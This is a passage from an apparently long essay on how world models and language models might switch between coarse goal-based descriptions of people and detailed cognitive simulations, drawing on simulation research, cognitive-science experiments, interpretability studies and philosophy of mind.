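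*Local-Access Generators for Basic Random Graph Models* (Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee, 2017) solves a precise version of this problem for large random networks. Its program generates only the parts of a network that somebody asks about. All the program's answers must be consistent with a single network, and that network must come from very nearly the right probability distribution (the fair-sample condition). The program meets both requirements even if the person asking knows how it works and has seen all its past random choices.

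Their work also shows why a list of past answers may not be enough. Suppose the network records friendships in an office, and somebody asks for Ann's first friend in alphabetical order. If the program answers "Dan", it has also decided that Bob and Carl are not her friends, so it must leave Ann out if later asked for Bob's friends. In a large network, one answer can settle thousands of such facts. Biswas and colleagues avoid updating each one separately, and the time per query grows only as a power of the logarithm of the network's size.

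A system can also stay consistent without remembering its answers if it keeps the random numbers that produced them. *Random local access for sampling k-SAT solutions* (Dong and Mani, 2024) shows how to do this for long lists of yes-or-no variables that must satisfy many rules. The algorithm computes any one variable from the rules and a fixed string of random bits, and its answers all fit the same solution, whatever the order of the questions. The proof requires each variable to appear in a limited number of rules.

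For the pedestrian, the system could store one random number between 0 and 1 and use it to pick her destination, with home below 0.5, the shop from 0.5 to 0.8, and the office above that. Her destination is consistent only while the evidence stays the same. A stored 0.6 means the shop at first but home after the left turn, because home then covers everything up to 0.71. If the system has already told someone that she is going to the shop, it can't then let her turn left.

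A game can make "home" true by storing it, but a forecaster who stores it for a real person will later assign zero probability to her arriving at the office, when the correct probability is 0.29. The forecaster should keep the whole set of samples, each internally consistent, so that new evidence can raise the weight of some and eliminate others.

Military modellers have also tried keeping the fine and coarse descriptions side by side. In *Consistency Maintenance using UNIFY*, Natrajan, Reynolds and Srinivasan (1995) proposed simulated objects that can supply their attributes at any level of detail on request. Natrajan's fuller version, *Consistency Maintenance in Concurrent Representations*, adds a graph of which attributes depend on which, so that a change at one level carries over to the other. This should stop tanks from jumping, but the system has to maintain the detail for as long as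 anyone might ask about it.

Detail can also spread from one agent to another, which modellers call chain disaggregation. A single tank that meets a battalion may force the simulation to split the battalion, and a radar plane that views the whole battlefield might force it to split everything. If the office worker's bad mood comes from an argument with a colleague, the colleague needs a memory of the argument too. Sunshine-Hill and Badler largely avoid this because their pedestrians choose goals independently. They also suggest partial alibis, which would specify the neighbourhood a pedestrian is heading for but not the building.

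A model can safely discard some details. Davis and Bigelow (1998), in *Experiments in Multiresolution Modeling (MRM)*, point out that the positions of troops today may have no bearing on their positions tomorrow if the unit moves in between. But the troops' exhaustion may well matter, so a good coarse model would keep some record of it.

*Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, offers a more exact test with two conditions for a summary of a system. The first, mediation, is that the system's parts are independent given the summary. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, regions far apart are independent given the temperature, so a simulation that stores the temperature can redraw the molecules in one region without checking the others. Similarly, an agent's walks home on Monday and Thursday might be independent given its home address. The second condition, redundancy, is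 that the summary can be worked out from any one part, as the temperature can from any region of the gas and the address can from one walk home. One yawn isn't enough to infer a bad night, so a system that discards its record of the bad night may be unable to recover it from the details it kept.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

A system can contradict itself without inventing any facts if it answers related queries at different levels of detail. Suppose the coarse model gives a probability of 0.10 that the office worker misses tomorrow's meeting (A). Another query is whether she will miss it and go to the wrong room (A and B). Because this query mentions the wrong room, the system switches to a more detailed model of her attention, which includes the changed sign and gives 0.15. These answers can't both be right, because every case of A and B is also a case of A.

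Anyone who can bet at these odds can guarantee a profit. The bettor buys a ticket from the system for 10 pence that is worth £1 if the agent misses the meeting, and sells the system a ticket for 15 pence that is worth £1 if the agent misses the meeting and goes to the wrong room. The bettor makes at least 5 pence, because whenever the second ticket pays out, so does the first. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

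*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, treats such conflicts as part of an unsolved problem for any reasoner smaller than the world it models. Limited processing power forces the reasoner to rely mostly on less accurate models and switch to more accurate ones as needed. Demski and Garrabrant write that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't give a very good account of how to do this, or of how to translate between models that don't line up. To rule out every Dutch book, a reasoner would have to know all the consequences of its beliefs. They take a weaker standard from work on logical induction, which is to rule out only the Dutch books that rely on quickly computable consequences. The two forecasts about the meeting fail even this standard, since comparing them once exposes the conflict, but a system that handles each query separately never compares them.

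Suppose the system does make it, and the fine model then gives 0.20 for missing the meeting. The system could adopt both of the fine model's numbers, 0.20 and 0.15, or it could keep the coarse 0.10 and use the fine model only for the share of missed meetings that involve the wrong room. That share is 0.15/0.20, or 75%, which makes the probability of A and B 0.075. Both repairs are coherent, and the choice depends on which level has better evidence. If the 0.10 comes from recent attendance records, it is probably worth keeping. If it comes only from the assumption that she wants to attend, the fine model may well be better.

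Many military simulations use the second repair. They calculate total aircraft losses with a coarse formula and then divide them among types of aircraft. Davis and Bigelow defend this practice because the coarse level often has information that the fine level lacks. A detailed simulation may have no rule that lets a commander withdraw from a losing battle, while historical loss rates reflect such decisions. They also describe a very detailed traffic simulation of Albuquerque that gave very poor results until researchers replaced it with one in which cars follow a few simple rules. So Dennett's view that predictions from a lower stance are generally more accurate has exceptions when the lower-level model is incomplete. Davis and Bigelow recommend calibrating each level against the others.

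Davis and Bigelow also distinguish two standards of agreement between levels. Weak consistency requires the coarse and fine models to give the same coarse results, which is much like the condition for validly merging states. Strong consistency requires that running the coarse model and then adding detail give the same fine results as running the fine model throughout. They would apply either standard only to the results that matter for the task, and only approximately. This helps an analyst who has one question to answer, but it is harder to do for a world model that takes any query, because the disagreements that will matter aren't known in advance.

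A world model can at least keep its detailed answers about an agent consistent with each other by counting them all in the same set of simulated days. If a worker misses a meeting in 20 of 100 simulated days, then she both misses it and goes to the wrong room in at most 20. Running separate simulations for each question doesn't guarantee this.

Demski and Garrabrant note that a contradiction between levels may be harmless, since coarse models are only approximations, or may reveal a serious fault in either model. The cause is often an unwritten assumption. Davis (1993), in *An Introduction to Variable-Resolution Modeling and Cross-Resolution Model Connection*, warned that models joined without redesign may run but are likely to cause trouble. A comment on the online post *Embedded World-Models* quotes his later explanation that components built for particular purposes depend on context, sometimes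 in unstated ways. In the meeting example, the coarse model relies on the assumption that the signs have not changed since last week. Comparing the two forecasts would expose this assumption, and the system could then correct its coarse forecast for everyone else meeting in that room.

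## Whether a bounded learner would come to switch

In most of the systems described so far, a designer supplied the cheap model, the costly model and the rule for choosing between them. A learner that somebody trains only to predict well might arrive at the same arrangement by itself. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. Computation or capacity is scarce.
2. Queries differ in how much detail they need.
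3. A cheap signal separates the queries that need more detail from the rest.
4. The learner can acquire a fine simulation of an agent.
5. Training selects the cheapest mix of descriptions that predicts well.

If all five premises are true, the learner should describe agents by their goals and rough rationality most of the time, and simulate them when a query requires it. If one is false, a learner with computation to spare may use the fine model for everything, and one that can't acquire a fine model will use the coarse one for everything. A learner might also memorise answers to the hard questions it meets most often, or run both models and average them. The premise that queries differ is hard to dispute, since the office worker's tiredness matters to the sign query but not to the coffee query, and the other premises are less secure.

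### A fixed amount of computation per token

A standard transformer, the network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes every token through the same stack of layers. A model with 64 layers applies all 64 to each token, whether the question is about coffee or about the changed sign. If a coarse description of the office worker needs only ten layers, the other 54 run anyway, so the coarse description saves no computation. If the fine description fits into 64 layers, the network can use it every time with no extra computation.

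A network could still do more of its useful work in the later layers when a problem is hard. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tested this in the Qwen2.5 family of language models. It estimated each model's effective depth, which is roughly the layer where the network stops overwriting the results of earlier layers and starts to reinforce them. In the 64-layer base model, this was layer 43 for completing everyday sentences, 46 for grade-school maths and 46 for high-school contest maths, even though the contest problems are far harder than the grade-school ones. The measures are rough, though. One of them gave effective depths of 20, 1 and 24 for the smallest reasoning model on the same three tasks. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also concludes that several Llama and Qwen models use no more layers for harder problems,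 but does not explain how they solve complex problems without adjusting their computation.

Some evidence points the other way. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tests models on stories about families, where working out how two people are related takes a varying number of steps. Some pretrained models reach plausible answers in fewer layers when the story is easy. The effect is clearest in models whose fine-tuning did not try to preserve their general language ability, so a general-purpose network may have fewer layers available for hard questions. But an early answer saves no computation unless the remaining layers are skipped.

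A network might also switch descriptions within a fixed pass because doing so improves accuracy, even if it saves no computation. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) studied small transformers that had to infer a hidden quantity from examples. A single layer was best when the quantity followed a bell curve, but several layers did better when the possibilities branched like a tree, because signals in the middle layers could steer which information the network used. The task was linear regression and involved no agents, but by analogy, a network might first infer that the office worker is tired and then apply what it has learned about tired people.

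Parameters are also scarce, but that is little reason to leave out the coarse description of an agent if it is much smaller than the fine one. If the fine description takes 100 times as many parameters, for example, adding the coarse one increases the total by only 1%. A shortage of parameters is a much better reason not to learn the fine description at all, especially if few queries need it.

### Models that can compute for longer

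The objection from fixed computation applies to a single pass. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and each token it writes takes another full pass. An answer that follows 500 tokens of reasoning therefore takes roughly 500 times as much computation as an immediate one-token answer. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions that other developers had trained to reason at length, and found no increase in effective depth. They attribute the reasoning versions' better results to the longer text rather than to deeper computation for each token. A default that needs little reasoning could save such a model a lot of computation, provided that its training penalizes length to some degree.

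Written reasoning also lets a model simulate longer sequences of steps. A single pass runs a fixed number of layers one after another, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute. If predicting what the office worker will do requires following her through 200 steps of noticing, remembering and deciding, a 64-layer network has to compress the steps or spread them over several passes.

Other designs vary the amount of computation within the pass. With early exit, the network stops at an intermediate layer once its answer seems good enough. With recurrent depth, it repeats the same block of layers for as many rounds as the input seems to need. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply recurrent depth to world models in *Looped World Models*. They point out that conventional world models spend as much computation on an object in free flight as on a collision. If a simple step needs one round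 of four layers where a conventional model would run 100 layers, recurrent depth reduces computation 25-fold.

That figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and Lu and colleagues mainly report accuracy on text-based science and household tasks. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) argues that accuracy can't support a claim about adaptive computation, which requires counting the layers or operations that actually ran, or measuring speed. Looped world models therefore show that one can build a world model that varies how much it computes, but not that it computes more where prediction is hard. The examples of hard steps are also collisions rather than decisions.

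### When people think about other minds

People are bounded learners who predict agents all day, so their behaviour is the most direct evidence of what such a learner does. Ying and colleagues built the treasure-chest game to test whether people pay attention to others only when it is worthwhile. The player has to reach a chest that may be behind a coloured barrier. One of several wizards of the same colour holds the amulet that opens the barrier. The player doesn't know which wizard has it, but another character on the map usually does. On each turn the player can move, which uses 3 points, or watch the other character take one step, which uses 1. Checking a wizard uses 5, and leftover points count towards a cash bonus.

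Their model, Rational Mentalizing, compares the expected cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

cost of watching = Σ pᵢ (Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about what the other character wants and believes, and pᵢ is its probability. Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch if the hypothesis were true, and Cᵢ is the effort it would then take to finish.

How useful it is to watch the other character depends on what that character wants. Suppose that acting now would lose the player 30 points on average, and that each step of watching loses one point. If the character is heading for a chest behind the barrier, four steps of watching will reveal the right wizard and reduce the expected loss from acting to 20. If it is heading for an open chest, two steps will make that clear, but the expected loss from acting will still be 30. When the two goals are equally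 likely, watching first loses 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 32 = 28 points on average, so the player should watch. When the chance that the character wants the chest behind the barrier is below one in four, the player should act now.

Ying and colleagues ran four experiments, with 298 participants after exclusions. The first had one expert character and one chest. Later ones added more chests, a second expert, and finally a novice who didn't know where the amulet was. Across all four, the concordance between the model's predictions and the number of steps people watched was 0.89, where 1 means the two are identical. They set every parameter in advance, which makes the fit more impressive.

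They also tested three versions with parts removed. One inferred goals and beliefs but ignored costs, and it watched for too long. Another compared costs but didn't reason about the character's goals or beliefs, and the third did neither. None had a concordance above 0.21. The fourth experiment shows why it matters both to reason about goals and beliefs and to compare costs. People watched the novice when there were few wizards and the novice stood near one, because its next move would show whether that wizard had the amulet. When there were many wizards, they watched the expert.

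This is good evidence that people weigh the benefit of learning about an agent against what they give up to learn it, but weaker evidence that they switch between coarse and fine descriptions. The experiments test when people choose to watch someone, and what people give up is points, not mental effort. To decide whether to watch, the model tracks a probability for every combination of the other character's goal and belief and simulates the character's future path under each one. It has therefore done most of the mentalizing before it decides to look away, and a person who followed the same procedure would have no low-effort way to tell whether to watch. Every description in the model is also intentional, made of goals, beliefs and near-optimal planning, so there is no finer level to switch to.

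The model captured the pattern across maps, but people also watched more than it predicted. Ying and colleagues suggest that people were guarding against errors in their own picture of the other character, or just curious.

### Choosing how deeply to mentalize

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) separates two steps that tests of social reasoning tend not to distinguish. A reasoner must first choose a depth of mentalizing, which is how many layers of beliefs about beliefs to consider, and then reason correctly at that depth. At the lowest level, the reasoner considers only its own plans. One level up, it models what the other person will do, and at the next, what the other person believes about the reasoner. Someone predicting the bookkeeper from the earlier example could stop at the bookkeeper's goals or also consider whether the bookkeeper thinks anyone is suspicious.

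Reasoning more deeply about other agents takes more time and effort and can make predictions worse. Wagner and colleagues note that shallow mentalizing is often enough when people cooperate, while deeper mentalizing is more useful when they compete. A reasoner may miss malicious intent if it stays shallow, or see threats that aren't there if it goes deep with a cooperative partner.

They argue that the usual tests for language models examine only the second step, because the question makes the required depth obvious. To check this, they asked three models to state the depth that each question in two benchmarks required. GPT-3.5 struggled, GPT-4o-mini did well and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would start to reason about someone's beliefs when nothing in the question prompts it to. On a more favourable reading, the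 wording of questions like these is an easily available signal of the required depth, and a language model can use it. Queries such as the one about the bookkeeper's unsupervised Friday contain no such signal.

Depth of mentalizing, or how many layers of beliefs about beliefs a model includes, is separate from resolution, or how much detail it includes about each agent. A model of what Ann thinks Bob thinks may describe both of them only by their goals and beliefs, while a detailed simulation of how Bob reads a sign involves no beliefs about beliefs. A learner could be good at adjusting either one without ever adjusting the other.

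### Blending instead of switching

A learner might also give some weight to both descriptions on every query. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, derive a result of this kind for perspective-taking. In their task, a speaker describes one object in a grid so that a listener can pick it out, and the listener can see some cells that the speaker can't. Each person gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to the other's point of view and the remaining 1 − w to their own. They choose w to maximise

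expected accuracy − β × w

where β is the cost of effort. If effort is free, full perspective-taking is best. At β = 0.1, the best weight is 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener.

Their experiments support the broader idea that people adjust to what a partner needs. In the first, with 83 pairs, speakers used 1.25 more words on average when they knew the listener might see objects hidden from the speaker, even though one word would have identified the target among the objects the speaker could see. In the second, some speakers read from a script that was less informative than natural speech, as the scripts in earlier studies had been. Listeners who heard it made fewer errors in later rounds, as expected if they had begun to put in more effort. Neither experiment shows directly that people mentally represent a weight of 0.33 or 0.55. In particular, any speaker who gives the listener's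 view some weight should use extra words.

The argument for a blend also assumes that a smaller weight takes less effort. This is reasonable if the weight stands for how often, or for how long, someone takes the other's perspective. It is false for a simulation that must finish before it gives an answer, because the simulation takes as much computation at a weight of 0.33 as at a weight of 1. The best policy is then either to run it and trust it or not to run it.

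Averaging the forecasts can still improve accuracy when both models are wrong. Suppose the true probability that the worker notices the sign is 0.17, the coarse model forecasts 0.45 and an overconfident fine model forecasts 0.02. The expected log loss is 0.632 nats for the coarse forecast and 0.682 for the fine one. Their average, a forecast of 0.235, has an expected loss of only 0.469. A learner with a mediocre simulation might therefore do best to use it only for hard queries, and even then to keep some weight on the coarse forecast.

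### Whether training can produce a simulation

The most detailed evidence that a network can learn to work through a sequence of future steps comes from chess. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with search, but the network alone can also choose a move in one pass through its 15 layers. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tests whether the network considers later moves when it chooses without search. One method replaces part of the network's internal activity with activity from a slightly altered position, to see whether its choice of move changes. Another trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict future moves from the network's internal activity.

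Cruz found traces of moves up to seven half-turns ahead, although the probe read the seventh poorly. The network also processed more than one line of play. How much a future move mattered varied greatly with the type of position, so the computation changes with the problem even though the amount of computation is fixed.

This is only a loose analogy for predicting people. The rules of chess fix what each move does to the board, so looking ahead requires no model of perception or memory. Only the opponent's replies involve another agent, and Cruz found no significant direct effect of the squares those replies moved to, except when a reply landed on the same square as one of the player's own moves. Probes recovered some information about the replies, so the network may use them indirectly. Nothing in the results suggests that it simulates the opponent's thinking.

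Results on language models concern agents directly, at least fictional ones. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which two characters in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The researchers asked the models what one character believes a container holds. They worked out how Llama-3-70B arrives at the answer and found similar mechanisms in two other models.

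As the model reads, it tags each character, container and drink with its order of appearance, and stores the tags for the matching character and container alongside each drink. When asked a question, it uses the tags for the character and container named there to find the matching drink, and then retrieves the word. If one character can see the other in the story, the model does a further lookup to retrieve what the observed character did. Prakash and colleagues confirmed these steps by swapping internal activity between pairs of stories. In one test, the correct answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the other. Swapping the activity in certain middle layers made the model answer "beer", because the swapped activity contained a pointer to the first drink in the story rather than the drink itself.

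The mechanism partly resembles refinement, because the model doesn't work out a particular belief until asked about it. But it then retrieves a record rather than stepping through what the character saw, noticed and remembered, and the record doesn't become more detailed when the question is harder. A list of who believes what is one part of an intentional description. The main tests used 80 stories at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they don't show what it does when it fails.

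*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which probes could read a character's belief separately from what the reader of the story knows. It also reports that frontier models match people on many tests of social reasoning but falter after simple changes to the tests. A faithful simulation of the characters should still give the right answers after such changes, so the failures suggest that the models rely partly on shortcuts.

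A language model has one advantage in learning to simulate people, which is that diaries, novels and transcripts record deliberation step by step. Learning to continue such texts gives the model direct practice at producing the next step. A detailed simulation might therefore appear more readily in written reasoning than inside a single forward pass, though the written steps may not match those of the person being simulated.

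### Detail that appears only when it is useful

The best evidence about when a network learns to model other agents comes from a cooking game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with memory to make soup with a partner. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. Each network was rewarded only for soup, and nothing in its design required it to model anyone. But it could choose which of the two tasks its partner worked on.

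Probes could read the partner's two speeds from the learner's memory, more accurately as an episode went on. The learner also adapted to partners whose speeds it had not met in training. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through an episode, soup production fell and then recovered. But when they trained a learner that couldn't influence its partner, its memory held much less information about the partner's abilities, less even than the memory of a learner trained with only one partner.

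This fits the principle that a computation has no value if it can't change a choice, and it supports the idea that training builds detail about agents where detail improves performance. But the learners represented only a pair of speeds, which is a coarse description of a partner's traits and not a simulation of its deliberation. The difference was also between separate networks trained under different conditions. Switching requires a single network to add detail for one question and leave it out for the next, and no network did this. Finally, Mon-Williams and colleagues used only one game.

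### What training rewards

Ordinary training scores a network on its predictions regardless of how much computation it uses, so it doesn't directly favor descriptions that need less. Designers of variable-depth networks have to add an incentive to save computation, and that incentive doesn't reliably lead the network to allocate computation well. Lu and colleagues, for example, include a term in their training objective to prevent the exit gate from always stopping after the first round or never stopping early.

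*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) tests two methods that let a language model with eight recurrent layers vary its depth. On a set of maths word problems, the first method used an average of 6.06 layers, falling to 6.00 when each problem had one extra clause and 5.98 when it had two, even though accuracy fell from 46% to 6%. The second method used about four layers throughout. Both methods used much less computation than the full eight layers and lost little accuracy, but neither used more layers on the harder problems, so they had learned a fixed policy that needed less computation rather than learning to switch.

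In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) investigated why learned stopping rules work less well than hoped. Their networks solved arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations and could apply the same block of layers up to six times. In the usual method, the network learns a gate that determines both when to stop and how much the error after each pass through the block counts in training. The alternative method fixes these error weights in advance, with more weight on early passes, and afterwards adds a simple rule that stops the network when it is confident enough.

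The simple rule reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 rounds, while a learned gate needed 2.8 and a more flexible gate needed 3.6. The network with fixed weights also took longer to become confident about longer expressions, so its confidence was a useful signal of difficulty even though it had never learned when to stop. When Popescu and colleagues froze that network and trained a new gate on it, the gate worked well. A new gate did not improve the network that had been trained jointly with its original gate, which suggests that joint training had damaged the underlying computation.

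On larger pretrained language models, the gap was much smaller. The best simple rule was more accurate than the learned gate in five of twelve comparisons and used fewer rounds in seven. Popescu and colleagues conclude only that present training methods mix up two jobs, not that learned stopping must fail. Cutting the average from 6 rounds to 1.26 made the small arithmetic network only 1.36 times as fast, because other parts of the network also took time.

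This result is mixed evidence for the argument about switching. A signal of difficulty that takes little compute can emerge without being trained for, but training the network to act on it may allocate computation less well than an engineer's rule. Confidence is also a better guide in arithmetic than in forecasts about people, because a network that gives a sum with high confidence has usually finished computing it, whereas a forecast based on an intentional description can have high confidence and still be wrong.

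### Shortcuts in place of simulation

A learner that often meets the same kind of hard question can learn a fast mapping from questions to answers, which replaces the slow computation it would otherwise repeat. This is called amortized inference. Suppose that refining a forecast takes 100 units of computation, and that learning a shortcut for one kind of query takes 10,000. After about 100 queries of that kind, the shortcut has saved as much computation as it took to learn. Frequent hard queries then become easy, so a learner that might have switched to handle them no longer needs to.

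Leela's developers created its network in this way, by letting a search program explore each position and then training the network to predict how often the search would visit each move. One pass through the network now replaces much of the search. On its own, the network plays at a rating between about 2100 and 2300 on the chess site Lichess, depending on the speed of the game.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show where the shortcut fails. They read off the move the network would choose after each layer. Under the same selection rules, the network solved 23,601 puzzles and "forgot" 8,648, meaning that its middle layers had the winning move but its final output didn't. In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead worked much as it does in the solved ones. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer moves.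 When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it recovered 72% of them.

Safe play is a sensible habit in most positions, and winning sacrifices are rare. The search would have put almost all its weight on the winning move, so the network's training target was right, but the network failed to reproduce it. Chess is only an analogy, but a model of people could plausibly fail in the same way. A network could compute that this particular bookkeeper will steal on Friday and still predict honesty, because honesty is nearly always the right answer. Both computations would then run in parallel and push the output in opposite directions, and nothing would trigger a switch from one to the other.

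Queries that are too rare for a shortcut may also be too rare for the learner to learn anything from them. In the office example, refinement reduces the loss on a hard query by 0.176 nats. If 5% of queries are hard, learning the fine model reduces average loss by 0.0088 nats. If only one kind of query is hard and it comes up once in 100,000 queries, the reduction is less than 0.000002 nats, and training is unlikely to produce a simulator and a trigger for so small a gain.

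A bounded learner is most likely to come to switch when hard queries are individually rare but collectively common, and one simulator can handle them all. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hard query, each making up one in 100,000 queries. Together they make up 1% of all queries, and a simulator that covers them all would improve the average loss by 0.0018 nats, a thousand times as much as one that covers a single kind. Learning 1,000 separate shortcuts would take 10 million units of computation. Each shortcut would have to be used 100 times to save as much computation as it took to learn, and it would take about 10 million queries of all kinds for that many of its own kind to come up.

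Human lapses may well have this structure. Tiredness, distraction and forgetting affect almost everything people do, in combinations too numerous to memorise. COGENT, the program that simulates computer users, used the same set of steps for every task and did modestly better than a direct prompt. That is some evidence that one simulator can serve many kinds of query, but people designed those steps, and a learner would have to discover them.

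## What it means for a model to contain a detailed agent

Suppose a model switches between intentional descriptions and cognitive simulations of people, and its developer announces that it contains no detailed agents. A detailed agent is a computation whose parts correspond to an agent's perceptions, beliefs and deliberation closely enough to reproduce its reasoning step by step. The announcement could mean any of four things:

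- Nothing stored: the model holds no procedure for simulating an agent in detail.
- Nothing running now: no detailed simulation runs while the model produces this answer.
- Nothing running ordinarily: no detailed simulation runs on ordinary queries.
- Nothing reachable: no possible query would start one.

Suppose a model of the office worker includes a simulator of her attention. When someone asks whether she will buy coffee, the model answers from its coarse description, so "nothing running now" is true. If 95% of queries are like this, "nothing running ordinarily" is also true. But the simulator is part of the model, and a query about the changed sign would start it, so "nothing stored" and "nothing reachable" are false. The developer and a critic could agree completely on how the model works and still disagree about whether it contains detailed agents.

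If no simulation is reachable, no query starts one, so both claims about running are also true. The model can still store a simulator that no query starts. A simulation can also be reachable when no simulator is stored, because the model can write one when it is needed. Wong and colleagues' system wrote a new small program for each story, and a sufficiently capable language model could write something like COGENT when a question required it.

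### Pedestrians, emulators and tables

In the simulated city described earlier, a pedestrian has no destination until the player follows her. Before that, the program stores only a rule for picking one at random. The case of a detailed agent has a similar structure, though a detailed agent involves much more than a destination.

An emulator is a program that makes one computer behave like another. For example, it can make a laptop behave like an old games console. If somebody installs an emulator and never opens it, it is stored on the disk but not running, and a double-click would start it. If an administrator blocks it from opening, it is still stored, but the user can no longer run it. If the administrator instead deletes it but leaves the internet connection on, the copy on the disk is gone, but the user can still download the emulator and run it.

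Some programming languages compute a value only when another part of the program requests it. A programmer can therefore define the infinite list of prime numbers, because the computer stores a rule and works out each prime on request. The thousandth prime, 7,919, is not in memory until then, but unlike the pedestrian's destination, it is already settled, because the rule allows no other result. Similarly, if a world model keeps a fixed set of random numbers for each person, what its simulated office worker would do is settled before anything computes it. If the model draws new random numbers each time, the office worker's action is not settled in advance.

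In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

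This machine satisfies all four readings, yet it gives the same replies as a detailed simulation of Aunt Bertha would. A model's answers alone therefore can't show whether it contains a detailed agent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute is about intelligence, whereas whether something is a detailed agent depends by definition on its inner steps.

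The table would be too large to build. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits each remark to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and still counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than an atom. McDermott says that if actors thought up the replies, the table would be a recording of their mental states. But an automatic procedure might convert a working model of Aunt Bertha's mind into a table, and McDermott argues that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original model.

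Whether or not he is right about mental states, filling in the table would presumably mean running the working model, or something close to it, on a vast number of conversations. The shortcuts a learner acquires through amortized inference are a realistic version of this. All four readings describe the finished model, so they can all be true of a model whose training included many detailed simulations.

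| | Stored | Running now | Running ordinarily | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching model, coffee query | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Switching model, sign query | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emulator that nobody opens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Emulator that the administrator blocks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Language model that could write a simulator | No | No | No | Yes |
| Block's table | No | No | No | No |

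### Is it there before anyone asks?

Someone who thinks the switching model contains no detailed agent might argue as follows:

1. A detailed agent is a computation that goes through an agent's perceptions, beliefs and deliberation step by step.
2. A computation is present only while it runs.
3. No such computation runs while the model answers the coffee query.
4. So the model contains no detailed agent.

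The premises support only the conclusion that no detailed agent is present during that answer. Extending this conclusion to the whole model requires assuming that whatever is inactive is absent, and we don't assume this about minds. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while it is at the front of someone's mind and standing, or dispositional, the rest of the time. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. The belief may be occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, but she doesn't lose it when she turns to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once.

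A defender of the argument can reply that deliberation is different from belief. Eve still believes that birds are cute when she is asleep, but she isn't deliberating. Since a detailed agent has to deliberate, a stored simulator is at most the means of producing one. This reply seems right, and it justifies saying that the model contains no detailed agent now, but it gives no reason to expect that the model will contain none on the next query.

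A critic might argue the opposite:

1. Some query would make the model simulate the office worker in detail.
2. That query only requests the simulation, and everything specific to her comes from the model.
3. A system already contains whatever it can produce from its own resources.
4. So the model already contains a detailed version of her.

Premise 3 is too strong. It implies that anyone who can multiply 347 by 29 already believes that the answer is 10,063. Being able to form a belief is different from having a standing belief like Eve's. If the model stores the office worker's home address, the address is comparable to Eve's belief. The simulated worker's thoughts as she walks past the sign are more like the product of 347 and 29 before anyone has worked it out. And if the model draws new random numbers for each simulation, no particular train of thought exists until a simulation runs.

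Premise 2 often fails too, because queries supply evidence, such as the remark about the sick child. A long enough query could describe the worker's whole life or even include a program that simulates her, which any general-purpose computer could run. If that counted as containing her, every laptop would contain a detailed version of everybody. A claim of "nothing reachable" is therefore informative only if it limits what the query may supply. For example, a developer could claim that no query under 100 words starts a detailed simulation of a person it only names.

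The critic is still right that the model already has a disposition to simulate people, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Block distinguishes dispositions, which are roughly what a system would do in response to each input, from capacities, which also depend on the system's internal state. A paralysed person can therefore have the capacity to reply sensibly without being disposed to. Suppose the developer penalises computation so heavily that no query ever triggers refinement. The model is then no longer disposed to simulate anyone, but it still has the capacity, and anyone who can lower the penalty can restore the disposition.

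A single occasion can also be a poor guide to a disposition. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses a person who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts as though they weren't. Schwitzgebel describes this as an occurrent judgment that diverges from a dispositional belief. We shouldn't decide what this person believes from one sincere statement alone, or what a model is disposed to simulate from one answer about coffee.

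### When a network counts as simulating someone

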